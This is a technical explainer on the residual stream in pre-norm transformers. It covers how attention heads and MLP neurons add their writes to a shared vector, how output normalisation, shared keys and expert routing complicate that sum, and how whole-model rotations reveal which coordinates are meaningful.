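# The residual stream as a shared coordinate system for interventions in pre-norm transformers

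## How a pre-norm transformer builds up its residual stream

The residual stream is the vector, or list of numbers, that a transformer keeps and updates for each word or word fragment in the text it processes. A transformer is a neural network, and nearly all large language models are transformers that compute how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Each part of the network takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so each final vector is the sum of everything the parts have contributed.

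That sum interests researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of their evidence comes from interventions, in which they alter something inside the network and observe how the output changes. If every part of the network adds to the same vector, researchers can compare different kinds of alteration by their effects on that vector. How well this works depends on the architecture, above all on where the network normalises its vectors.

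### From tokens to scores

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A learned table, the embedding matrix, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and each input token's vector is the starting value of its stream. Older models also added a vector that encoded the token's position. Most current models instead supply the position inside the attention calculation (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*), so the starting value does not include it.

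The stream then passes through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention block moves information between tokens. For a given token, it assigns proportions to that token and the ones before it, computes a vector from each of their streams, and adds up the vectors in those proportions. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get one number for each of many neurons, applies a nonlinear function to those numbers (the simplest sets negative ones to zero), and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the width of the stream. Each sublayer's output must have the same width as the stream because the two are added together. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, embeddings and sublayer outputs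 all have 512 entries.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final stream vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

One operation is still missing. Stream vectors differ in size from token to token and from layer to layer, and networks train badly when the inputs to their sublayers vary too much in scale. A normalisation step fixes the scale. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheap version, RMSNorm. For a vector z with d entries,

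RMS(z) = √( (1/d) Σᵢ zᵢ² )

RMSNorm(z)ᵢ = gᵢ · zᵢ / RMS(z)

where g is the gain, a learned multiplier for each coordinate. With every gain at 1, the output has length √d whatever the length of the input, so doubling z changes nothing. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries before it divides. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that the subtraction did little good. Dropping it gave them comparable results in translation and other tasks, and cut running time by 7% to 64% depending on the model.

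### The running sum

In a pre-norm transformer each sublayer takes in a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the unnormalised original. Stack the stream vectors of all tokens as the rows of a matrix Z, so that a vector multiplies a weight matrix from the left. Layer k then makes two updates, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write in this form:

Z′ₖ = Zₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(Norm(Zₖ₋₁))

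Zₖ = Z′ₖ + MLPₖ(Norm(Z′ₖ))

The normalised copy is what a sublayer reads, through its own weight matrices, and the vector it adds for a token is its write. No operation rescales Z itself between one layer and the next. It is therefore possible to substitute each update into the one after it, all the way up a stack of n layers:

Zₙ = Z₀ + Σₖ [ Attnₖ(Norm(Zₖ₋₁)) + MLPₖ(Norm(Z′ₖ)) ], with k running from 1 to n.

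The final stream is the sum of the embedding and every sublayer's write. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this additive view central to their field because it lets them split a model's computation into contributions from single components. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers, the sum for each token consists of an embedding and 192 sublayer writes, each with a coefficient of exactly one. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) builds on a newer design that instead learns a weight for each earlier contribution.

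The sum is exact, but its terms depend on one another. Each sublayer computes its write from a stream that already contains the earlier writes, so deleting the write of a head in layer 3 generally changes what later layers write too. The sum shows what each part contributed in a particular run, given what the others did.

Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, a token's embedding is (3, 1), and an attention head writes (1, 3). The stream is now (4, 4). Its root mean square is √((16 + 16)/2) = 4, so normalization with unit gain divides the stream by 4, and the MLP reads (1, 1). One neuron in the MLP has activation 2 on this input, for example by adding the two entries, and its output row is (2, −1). It writes 2 × (2, −1) = (4, −2), and the stream ends at (8, 2).

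The neuron reads the normalized vector (1, 1) but adds its output to the unnormalized (4, 4). This is the defining feature of pre-norm, and it keeps both the embedding and the head's write at full size in (8, 2). The toy example needs RMSNorm because LayerNorm would subtract the mean of (4, 4) and leave the MLP with (0, 0).

### Post-norm, and why large models gave it up

The original transformer placed the normalisation elsewhere. In *Attention Is All You Need* each sublayer adds its output to its input, and the network then normalises the result:

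Z′ₖ = Norm(Zₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(Zₖ₋₁))

Zₖ = Norm(Z′ₖ + MLPₖ(Z′ₖ))

A post-norm transformer normalises the stream itself after each write. In the toy example with the same writes, the head brings the stream to (4, 4), and normalisation turns it into (1, 1). The neuron receives the same input as before and writes the same (4, −2), which gives (5, −1). The next normalisation divides that by √13, about 3.61.

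| Contribution | In the final pre-norm stream | In the final post-norm stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | (3, 1) | (0.21, 0.07) |
| Head | (1, 3) | (0.07, 0.21) |
| Neuron | (4, −2) | (1.11, −0.55) |
| Total | (8, 2) | (1.39, −0.28) |

The post-norm vector is still a sum of contributions, but each has gone through every later normalisation. The embedding is about 71% as long as the neuron's write under pre-norm, but only about 18% as long under post-norm. The divisors also depend on the token. If the stream had reached (8, 8) on another token, the network would have divided the head's write by 8 instead of 4. A given write therefore has no fixed size in the final vector, so that vector is awkward to use as a common scale.

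Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, also locate the difference between pre-norm and post-norm in the shortcut, the path that carries the old stream past the sublayer. They point out that sublayers receive normalised input under both designs, but only post-norm normalises the shortcut.

Designers switched to pre-norm because deep post-norm models are hard to train, not to make models easier to interpret. Training adjusts each weight using its gradient, which measures how the error would change with that weight and is computed backward from the output to the first layer. *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (Wang, Li et al., 2019) derives the gradients for both designs. Under pre-norm, the gradient at an early sublayer is the gradient at the top multiplied by the sum of one and some other terms, and the one is present at any depth. Under post-norm, the gradient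 is multiplied by another factor at every normalisation it passes through. Chen and Wei estimate that factor at roughly 1/√2 when training begins, so forty sublayers would shrink the gradient by a factor of about a million.

Wang and colleagues found that the advantage of pre-norm in their translation models came with encoder depth. With the usual six encoder layers, post-norm scored slightly higher on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, at 27.5 against 27.1 for pre-norm. With 20 layers, or 40 sublayers, the pre-norm model scored 28.9, while the post-norm model failed to train, with gradients near zero in its lowest layers.

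Shallow post-norm models needed a warm-up, a phase in which the size of the training steps rises slowly from almost nothing. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a post-norm model on German–English translation without warm-up and got a BLEU score of 8.45. With warm-up it scored about 34, which a pre-norm model reached without warm-up. They traced the difference mathematically to the gradients near the output, which at initialisation are large in a post-norm model but shrink as layers are added in a pre-norm one. Pre-norm has since become the default, and is used in GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA among others.

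A drawback of pre-norm is that nothing shrinks the sum. Xiong and colleagues also proved that at initialisation the stream's expected squared length grows in proportion to depth. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, attribute some persistent weaknesses of pre-norm models, including deep layers that contribute little, to the accumulation of writes. One remedy, peri-norm, also normalises each write before adding it to the stream. The unrolled sum keeps the same form, but the writes in it are normalised.

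Other researchers are trying to revive post-norm. Chen and Wei built a post-norm variant, KEEL, that strengthens the shortcut before normalising, and trained it at depths beyond 1,000 layers with better results than pre-norm. Trochelmann and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage in their own setting, where KEEL reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 20.32, against 20.24 for a well-tuned pre-norm model. Their own post-norm method, KiteNorm, reached 19.08, and plain post-norm 24.81. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared plain pre-norm and post-norm across more than 1,500 training runs and found that post-norm was harder to tune at every stage and that pre-norm scaled better over the sizes tested, up to 134 million parameters. The KiteNorm models go up to 1.3 billion parameters, which is still small. It seems safe to assume that most existing large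 models are pre-norm, but less safe to assume that future ones will be. If a post-norm design did replace pre-norm, the residual stream would no longer be a plain sum.

### From residual networks to a communication channel

Adding a block's output to its input is older than the transformer. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) used it to train very deep image classifiers, in which each block computes a function F(x) of its input x and adds it to x. That first version applied a nonlinear function after each addition, so the result after several blocks was not simply the original input plus the blocks' outputs.

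A few months later He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, removed the obstruction. They showed that if nothing but addition happens on the shortcut, the signal at any deep block equals the signal at any shallower block plus the outputs of the blocks in between. This is the unrolled sum, which they wrote down before transformers existed. They then tested how much a clean shortcut mattered in a 110-layer network that classified small photographs. The original design had an error of 6.61%. Normalising after the addition raised it to 8.17%, and halving both the shortcut and the block's output raised it to 12.35%. Moving the normalisation and the nonlinearity off the shortcut, in front of the block's weights, lowered it to 6.37%. Pre-norm applies the same rearrangement to a transformer. The 2017 transformer kept the addition but put a normalisation back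 on the main path, and researchers took another three years or so to establish that normalisation worked better off that path.

All these authors used the shortcut to help with training. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied it in its own right. They preferred the name "residual stream" to the common "embedding", and credited the design to highway networks, LSTMs and residual networks. They described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets the layers pass information to one another.

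Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a token's embedding can reach the unembedding without going through any layer. This direct path can only affect which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". Addition also means that what a component writes stays in the stream until another component writes its negative. In the toy example, only a write of (−1, −3) would remove what the head wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear information this way, such as neurons whose output weights point almost exactly opposite to their input weights.

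They worked this out in simple models with at most two layers and, for most of the paper, no MLPs. They left out biases, which is harmless, and normalisation, on the grounds that it can be merged into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". That scaling, which is the division by 4 in the toy example, matters because it differs from token to token and a change to the stream can change it. Barez and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both follow the custom of omitting normalisation from the notation, though the models that interest them have dozens of layers, with MLPs in each and normalisation before every sublayer.

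Researchers now make broader claims about the residual stream than Elhage and colleagues did. Activation interventions change a vector while the model runs, and parameter interventions change the model's weights. Sun and colleagues, who use both, hold that the stream gives them "a common coordinate system". The claim to be tested is that either kind of change can be described as a shift in this one space.

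In the toy example, adding (1, 0) to the final stream moves it from (8, 2) to (9, 2). Changing the neuron's output row from (2, −1) to (2.5, −1) has the same effect, because the neuron's activation is 2 and it now writes (5, −2) instead of (4, −2). On a token where the activation is 0, the edited row adds nothing, but the added vector still moves the stream by (1, 0).

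## Attention heads and MLP neurons as units that write to the stream

In the toy example, the attention head and the MLP neuron each had their own write. But a real sublayer produces one vector per token, using large matrix multiplications that process all its heads or neurons together. To identify a particular head's write, we first have to show that this vector is a sum with a separate term for that head.

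Sun and colleagues call a component for which this works a write-back unit. Stated exactly, a sublayer splits into write-back units if its output for each token has the form

output = Σᵤ aᵤWᵤ + b

where u runs over the units. The activation aᵤ is a number or a short vector that the unit computes from what it reads. The output map Wᵤ consists of the rows of the sublayer's last matrix that multiply aᵤ and nothing else. The bias b is a constant vector that some models add at the end. The unit's write is aᵤWᵤ.

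### The write of an attention head

Let X hold the normalised stream vectors of all tokens, one per row. Head h has a query matrix Qₕ, a key matrix Kₕ and a value matrix Vₕ, each of which turns a stream vector into a shorter one with c entries. The head compares queries with keys to get its attention proportions, and then mixes the values in those proportions:

Pₕ = softmax( (XQₕ)(XKₕ)ᵀ / √c + M )

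Rₕ = PₕXVₕ

M is a mask that sets the proportions for later tokens to zero. The rows of Rₕ have only c entries, so they are too short to add to the stream. The original transformer lays the outputs of all heads side by side and multiplies the resulting row by one output matrix O.

Elhage and colleagues cut O into blocks of c rows, one block per head. The first c entries of the long row only ever meet the first c rows of O, the next c entries meet the next c rows, and so on. Therefore

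[R₁ R₂ R₃ …] O = R₁O₁ + R₂O₂ + R₃O₃ + …

and each term on the right is the write of one head. The two sides are exactly equal. Programmers prefer the left-hand side because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

In the toy stream, let each head have a width of one, so that its output for a token is a single number. The head that writes (1, 3) has output 1 and the row (1, 3) in O. A second head in the same block has output 2 and the row (0, 2). Multiplying the joined output (1, 2) by the matrix with those two rows gives (1, 7), the sum of the first head's (1, 3) and the second head's (0, 4).

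Heads in real models are wider, but still narrow compared with the stream. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), has a stream of 4,096 coordinates and 32 heads of width 128 in each layer. Each head can write only within a 128-dimensional subspace of the stream, whatever it reads.

### The write of an MLP neuron

The MLPs in most recent language models use a design named SwiGLU, which has three matrices instead of two. With Y for the normalised stream that the MLP reads,

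MLP(Y) = ( SiLU(YG) ⊙ (YU) ) D

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, G is the gate projection, U the up-projection and D the down-projection. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. For a token with normalised vector y, neuron j has the activation

aⱼ = SiLU(yGⱼ) · (yUⱼ)

where Gⱼ and Uⱼ are the j-th columns of G and U. Multiplying the row of all activations by D gives Σⱼ aⱼDⱼ, with Dⱼ the j-th row of D, so the neuron's write is aⱼDⱼ. The toy neuron's 2 × (2, −1) has this form. A neuron can therefore write only along one line. In a SwiGLU MLP it can write in either direction along that line, because the factor yUⱼ may be negative.

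Adding a neuron to an MLP shows that the sum over neurons is exact. *Transformer-Patcher* (2023) edits a model by adding a neuron to its last MLP, and derives that the MLP's output changes by exactly the new neuron's activation times its row of the output weight matrix.

The stream at any point is the sum of the embedding, one write from each earlier head and neuron, and any biases. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) builds on this identity to score every pair of units in a model by how well the directions one writes match those the other reads.

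The individual writes cannot be recovered from their sum, though. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, as Elhage and colleagues point out, so many different combinations of writes produce the same stream vector. Finding out what a neuron wrote requires recording its activation inside the MLP.

### What the split takes for granted

Treating heads and neurons as units that researchers can change one at a time involves five assumptions:

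- After a unit's own output map, its write undergoes nothing but addition.
- The unit owns the weights that a researcher wants to change, in the sense that no other unit uses them.
- Units in the same sublayer do not read one another.
- Shared biases belong to no unit.
- The chosen grain, a head or a neuron, is a sensible piece of the computation.

Biases are the easiest complication to handle. Elhage and colleagues remove them from the notation by giving the stream an extra coordinate that always equals 1, which turns a bias into an ordinary row of weights. An output bias is like a neuron whose activation never changes. It adds the same vector on every token, so it cancels when researchers compare two runs of one model, but not when they compare a model with a fine-tuned copy whose biases differ. A bias on a head's values also adds a constant vector to the stream, because the attention proportions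 sum to one. That vector is part of the head's output, since the model adds the bias before applying the output block Oₕ.

Units within a sublayer are also independent in an ordinary transformer, where all heads in a block read the same normalised stream. If a researcher replaces the outputs of two heads in one block, the block's output changes by the sum of the changes from replacing each head's output alone. The effects on later sublayers do not necessarily add in this way.

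Additivity alone does not determine how finely to divide the writes into units. A head of width 128 writes a sum of 128 smaller vectors, one for each entry of its output, and these add as exactly as heads do. The head is a distinct unit because all 128 entries share the same attention weights. The individual entries are arbitrary, since one can rotate the head's internal space, changing every entry, and adjust its block of the output matrix so that the head writes the same vector as before. Neurons do not allow such a rotation, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, therefore call neuron activations a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture determines these axes.

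### Heads that share keys and values

When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and this store becomes very large for long texts. Grouped-query attention shrinks it by having several heads use the same key and value matrices. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has 40 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, while in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions each head has its own set. Multi-query attention uses a single set for all heads, and multi-head latent attention compresses keys and values into a smaller vector. According to *Your Query Is My Key* (2026), all three schemes leave each head's queries independent.

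None of this affects the sum. Every head still computes its own proportions and output and has its own block of O, but it shares its key and value weights with other heads. Suppose the two toy heads share a value matrix and someone doubles it. The writes (1, 3) and (0, 4) become (2, 6) and (0, 8), and we cannot determine from any measurement of the result what doubling only the first head's values would have done. For this reason, Sun and colleagues leave out the shared matrices when they swap a head's weights between models.

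Researchers who change activations can avoid the problem. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) replaces each head's output just before the output projection, where every query head has its own vector. Researchers can also change the inputs to a single head. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examines a vision–language model in which four query heads share each group of keys. It recomputes one head's attention scores using keys from another image, while the other three heads keep using the original keys. Some software keeps a separate copy of the shared matrices for every query head. Editing one copy isolates the head, but the original architecture could not store the edited network.

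Sharing can extend beyond a group of heads. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists 16 query heads and 2 sets of keys and values for the layers of the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 that attend to the whole text. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) adds that these layers reuse their keys as values, so editing the key weights changes both where a head attends and what it copies. Even with this sharing, the heads' writes would add up exactly if Gemma did not also normalise them.

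### Models that normalise a sublayer's output

Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4 as having "pre-norm and post-norm". The second term is confusing, because it does not refer to the post-norm of the original transformer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) gives the update for Gemma 2, the first of the family to work this way:

x + Norm(Sublayer(Norm(x)))

This is the peri-norm arrangement. Gemma 3 has the same extra normalisations after its attention and MLP blocks. OLMo 2 keeps the output normalisation but drops the input normalisation, giving x + Norm(Sublayer(x)), and *Olmo 3* (2025) largely follows the OLMo 2 architecture. *LayerRoPE* (2026) also classifies OLMo 2 as post-norm, but warns in a footnote that the original design was different.

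Designers normalise sublayer outputs to keep training stable. *Peri-LN* (2025) argues that this prevents sudden spikes in the stream and makes the stream's variance grow by a roughly constant amount per sublayer. The OLMo 2 team adopted output normalisation, along with several other changes, after spikes in the training error threatened their larger runs.

For whole sublayers, the running sum survives. For heads and neurons, the normalisation sits between the output map and the stream, just where the split requires plain addition. Write wᵤ for the raw write of unit u and s for the sum of all raw writes in the sublayer. Then

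RMSNorm(s) = Σᵤ g ⊙ wᵤ / RMS(s)

with g the learned gain. The output still splits into one share per unit, and the shares add up exactly. But the divisor RMS(s) depends on every unit at once. With both toy heads active, s is (1, 7) and its root mean square is 5. The table shows what happens, with unit gain, when a researcher silences the second head.

| | Both heads active | Second head silenced |
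| --- | --- | --- |
| First head's raw write | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Second head's raw write | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Divisor | 5 | 2.24 |
| First head's share | (0.20, 0.60) | (0.45, 1.34) |
| Second head's share | (0, 0.80) | (0, 0) |
| Added to the stream | (0.20, 1.40) | (0.45, 1.34) |

The second coordinate falls by 0.06, rather than the 0.80 one would expect from the second head's share, because the first head's share more than doubles even though its computation is unchanged. Doubling both raw writes, as in the example of the shared value matrix, would have no effect.

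The same holds for small edits. If a researcher adds a small vector δ to one unit's raw write, the sublayer's output changes by approximately

g ⊙ ( δ − (δ·s / s·s) s ) / RMS(s)

so the part of δ that points along s disappears. An edit that strengthens what the sublayer as a whole is already writing does almost nothing.

In these models, a finished run can therefore be split into additive contributions from each unit, but those contributions don't predict what happens when one unit changes. Strictly, the smallest unit that writes to the stream in Gemma 4 or OLMo 2 is the entire sublayer. Intervening on a single head requires either recomputing the normalisation after each change or freezing the divisor and accepting an approximation.

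Gemma 4 has two other peculiarities, but neither is as serious. Each block includes a scalar to keep activations within the range of a 16-bit number format. Because the scalar is fixed, it multiplies every write it applies to by the same known factor. The two smallest models also have per-layer embeddings, which add a contribution that comes from no head or neuron, so a complete sum needs extra terms.

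### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many large models replace the single MLP with a set of smaller ones, the experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, selects a few and gives each a weight. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 selects 8 of 128 experts and always runs one more that all tokens share. GPT-OSS-20B selects 4 of 32. The write of neuron j in expert e is then

pₑ · aₑⱼ · Dₑⱼ

where pₑ is the router's weight for that expert, or zero if the router did not select it. These writes add up as in any other MLP.

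Each neuron still has its own columns and row, but the router's weights belong to no neuron. For most tokens, the layer skips most of its neurons. Editing an expert changes nothing for a token that isn't routed to it, and an edit anywhere earlier in the network can change which experts the router picks. The selected experts are not quite independent, because the model rescales their routing weights together, so swapping out one expert changes the weights of the rest.

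Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much the switching matters in Gemma 4 and in Qwen3.6, which selects 8 of 256 experts. They replaced an active expert with an inactive one in two or three layers at a time and recorded the change in the gap between the scores of two candidate answers. They then tried to predict that change from first and second derivatives sampled at five points between the original and the replacement.

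On Qwen, the average effect was about 0.108 and the prediction's average error was 0.055, roughly half as large. When Xu and colleagues forced later layers to keep their original experts, the error fell to 0.0002 on Qwen and from 0.122 to 0.001 on Gemma, while the effects shrank by less than 10%. Sampling the derivatives at twenty points instead of five barely reduced the error. This fits the explanation that the scores jump when a layer switches experts, since no derivative captures a jump. At least one later layer had switched experts in 91.5% of the Qwen trials and 83.5% of the Gemma trials.

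This is strong evidence that switching experts makes the predictions worse, but it doesn't measure how much of an expert's influence runs through switching, because forcing the experts to stay the same also changes the effect being predicted. The experiments covered only three chosen layers, at the last token of multiple-choice questions. They also illustrate how little we can infer about effects further on from the fact that writes are additive. When Xu and colleagues predicted the effects of combined replacements by adding the measured effects of single ones, they found 69% of the five most influential combinations on Qwen and 77% on Gemma.

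Gemma also normalises the mixture of selected experts before adding it to the stream. Xu and colleagues calculate the divisor from the inner products between the experts' outputs. The divisor grows when two experts write in similar directions, which reduces each one's contribution, and shrinks when they write in opposite directions. Additivity fails here too, because of the output normalisation rather than the routing.

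### Functions spread over several units

A single head can satisfy every formal condition for a unit and still be the wrong unit to study. Wang grouped the heads of several small models into communities according to how strongly they connect through the stream. One community contained all five known induction heads, which let a model copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Removing the community destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from its context. The group performs the copying together, so a study of any one head would find only part of the function.

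Wang also searched for the part of the stream that these connections use. Deleting a two-dimensional subspace destroyed between 82% and 96% of the induction ability in six models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. So a function that takes many heads may still occupy a very small part of the stream. The subspace may also carry other information, which deletion would remove too. These results cast doubt only on the assumption that a single head is the right size of unit, since the heads' writes still add up and each head still has its own weights.

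Many researchers have responded by giving up the model's own parts and learning new ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct an activation vector x from a few active features out of a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses a form that reads, in row vectors,

f = ReLU(xE + b)

x̂ = fF

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the rows of F are the features' directions. Each feature contributes its activation times its row, just as a neuron does. But x̂ is only an approximation, and the exact identity is

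x = Σᵢ fᵢFᵢ + ε

with an error ε that belongs to no feature. If a dictionary reconstructs the toy neuron's write (4, −2) as (3.5, −2), the remaining (0.5, 0) has to come from somewhere, or the stream will be wrong from that point on.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) handles the dictionaries' reconstruction error in Gemma-2-2B by computing it on the original input and holding it constant, so that the model with the dictionaries inserted gives the same outputs as before. This restores the sum, but it adds a term that nobody can interpret and that does not change when the features do. Dictionaries also have other defects. When the 2023 paper applied its method to MLPs, many features never became active. Arora and colleagues add that features may split one concept into several or absorb parts of one another. Heads and neurons have no reconstruction error because they produced the vector.

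In a test of subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to preserve Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the correct verb when every other unit was held at its average activation. They used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" and not "has", and looked for the smallest set of units that preserved this preference. The set of neurons was as compact as the sets they found with dictionary features, although the case for learned features had been that neurons are too tangled to explain anything compactly.

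Earlier comparisons favoured dictionaries partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. Each coordinate mixes the writes of all the MLP's neurons, and this made the sets about a hundred times larger than neuron activations did. The rest of the gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to a better method of estimating each unit's importance. Agreement is a simple task, and a small set of neurons is not necessarily one that a person can understand. Still, the result removes much of the reason to dismiss neurons as units.

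Features also differ from neurons in that they have no weights in the model for researchers to edit. The rows of F are weights of the dictionary. Researchers can still add a multiple of a feature's direction to the stream, which is an ordinary activation intervention and does not require the feature to correspond to any part of the model. But to change the model so that it writes more of a feature, they have to edit the weights of the heads and neurons that produce it, and those usually serve other features as well.

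## What it means for all components to share one set of coordinates

To add a direction to the stream, or to check whether a later head can pick up what a neuron wrote, researchers need vectors from different parts of a model to be comparable. They usually justify this by saying that all components share one coordinate system. That can mean three things:

- All components read and write vectors with the same number of entries.
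- The weights of all components refer to the same axes.
- Each axis has a meaning of its own, so that a large value in, say, coordinate 300 stands for something.

The first claim holds in every transformer, but it establishes very little. Two unrelated models can both have streams of 768 coordinates, and a write from one would still be noise in the other. (A model and its fine-tuned copy are a harder case.)

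Interventions depend on the second claim. During training, a neuron's read weights adapt to the coordinates in which earlier components happen to write, so the trained weights work together only in a common frame, meaning one choice of axes. The third claim doesn't follow from this, because components can share a frame whose axes mean nothing, just as surveyors can share a map grid whose lines follow no road or river.

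The same direction has different coordinates under different choices of axes. For example, the toy head writes along the unit vector (0.32, 0.95), but those numbers would change if we described the same direction using other axes.

### Rotating a whole model

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can rotate the stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing what the model does. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this for transformers with RMSNorm. Let Q (unrelated to the query matrices) be a square matrix with QQᵀ = I. Multiplying by such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors, so it preserves their lengths and the angles between them. Now change the model's weights as follows:

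- Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with WQ. This includes the embedding matrix, and output biases change in the same way.
- Replace every matrix R that reads from the stream with QᵀR. This includes the unembedding.

The stream now starts as zQ instead of z. Its root mean square is the same as before, so with unit gain the normalised stream is Norm(z)Q. A component that reads it computes

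Norm(z)Q · QᵀR = Norm(z)R

which is what it computed in the original model. Its queries, keys, values and neuron activations are therefore unchanged, and so is everything its nonlinear functions do with them. It writes aWQ where it used to write aW, and the new stream is (z + aW)Q. The same argument applies to every later sublayer, until the unembedding cancels the last Q and produces the original scores.

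We have to remove the gains first, because multiplying each coordinate by its own factor doesn't commute with a rotation. A gain always comes just before a read matrix R, so we can fold it into R by multiplying each row by the gain for that coordinate. All gains are then 1, and the argument holds.

This is easy to check in the toy model, where a quarter turn takes (a, b) to (−b, a) and the neuron adds its two inputs.

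| | Original | After a quarter turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Head's write | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) |
| Stream | (4, 4) | (−4, 4) |
| Normalised stream | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Neuron's read weights | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Neuron's activation | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron's write | (4, −2) | (2, 4) |
| Final stream | (8, 2) | (−2, 8) |

The neuron writes mostly to the first coordinate in the original model and mostly to the second in the turned model, but the two models give the same output on every input. We can choose any frame, as long as we use the same one for every component. If we turned everything except the neuron's read weights, the neuron would apply (1, 1) to (−1, 1) and get an activation of 0.

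LayerNorm limits which rotations Q are allowed, because it subtracts the mean, which removes the part of the vector along (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation usually moves that part to a different direction, but LayerNorm still removes whatever lies along (1, 1, …, 1). In the toy model, LayerNorm would reduce (4, 4) to zero but would turn the rotated vector (−4, 4) into (−1, 1). One solution is to use only rotations that leave the all-ones line in place. *SliceGPT* uses a more general method, which subtracts the mean from every embedding and from every row of every write matrix in advance. The stream then always has mean zero, so LayerNorm behaves like RMSNorm and any rotation is allowed.

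*DOTResize* (2025) notes that stretching the stream changes what the model computes, because RMSNorm commutes with rotations but not with invertible matrices in general. If we double the first toy coordinate and halve the matching read weights, the stream (4, 4) becomes (8, 4), its root mean square rises from 4 to 6.3, and the neuron's activation falls from 2 to 1.3. No fixed change to the weights can correct this error, because it differs from token to token.

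Any invertible change of coordinates preserves the product of a write and a read, as long as the reads change by the inverse, but only rotations preserve both the lengths of writes and the angles between them. RMSNorm divides by length, which fixes how length is measured in the stream, so researchers can reasonably compare two writes by the cosine of the angle between them.

Gemma 4 and OLMo 2 can't be rotated quite as freely. They apply a gain to each sublayer's output just before adding it to the residual stream, with no matrix in between to absorb the gain. A rotated version can still compute the same function, but it needs an extra matrix after every output normalisation.

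Engineers use this freedom to compress models. Quantisation stores numbers with very few bits, which works badly if one coordinate is far larger than the others, because the scale must be wide enough to include it. A rotation spreads the large value across coordinates. For example, rotating (8, 0) by 45 degrees gives (5.7, 5.7). In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) folded a random rotation into the weights of Llama-2-70B, added some smaller rotations inside the sublayers, and stored weights and activations in 4 bits. Perplexity rose by at most 0.47.

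*SliceGPT* prunes the stream by rotating it onto its principal components, the axes along which its vectors vary most, and deleting the coordinates that vary least. Cutting a quarter of Llama-2-70B this way preserved 96% of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks, or 99% after brief retraining. Without the rotation, deleting a few of the smallest columns raised perplexity into the thousands. *SliceGPT* also uses a different rotation for each block, which requires an additional matrix on the shortcut to convert the old stream from one block's coordinates to the next. *TopK-Guided* (2026), a method for skipping small activations, still uses weights rotated this way.

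### Trained models favour some axes anyway

Tim Dettmers, a researcher on quantisation, found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times those of any other. If training favoured no particular axes, any large feature of the stream would instead point in an arbitrary direction and spread over all coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why these outliers line up with single axes. They reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates were outliers in a typical layer.

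One test of whether the coordinate axes are special uses the kurtosis of a residual stream vector's entries, which is the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their variance. The entries of a random direction in a large space look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. If one coordinate dominates, kurtosis approaches the number of coordinates. A value well above 3 therefore indicates that the axes are special, although a value of 3 does not prove that they aren't. The model's residual stream vectors had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

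LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers, because it is the only operation in a standard transformer that depends on the axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah replaced it with an RMSNorm that had a single gain for all coordinates, and the outliers remained. Rounding error was another possible cause, since it could make it useful to keep large and small values in separate coordinates. But when they rotated the trained model at random, its loss changed by much less than it differs between training runs with different random seeds. So the trained model doesn't depend on the outliers lying along axes.

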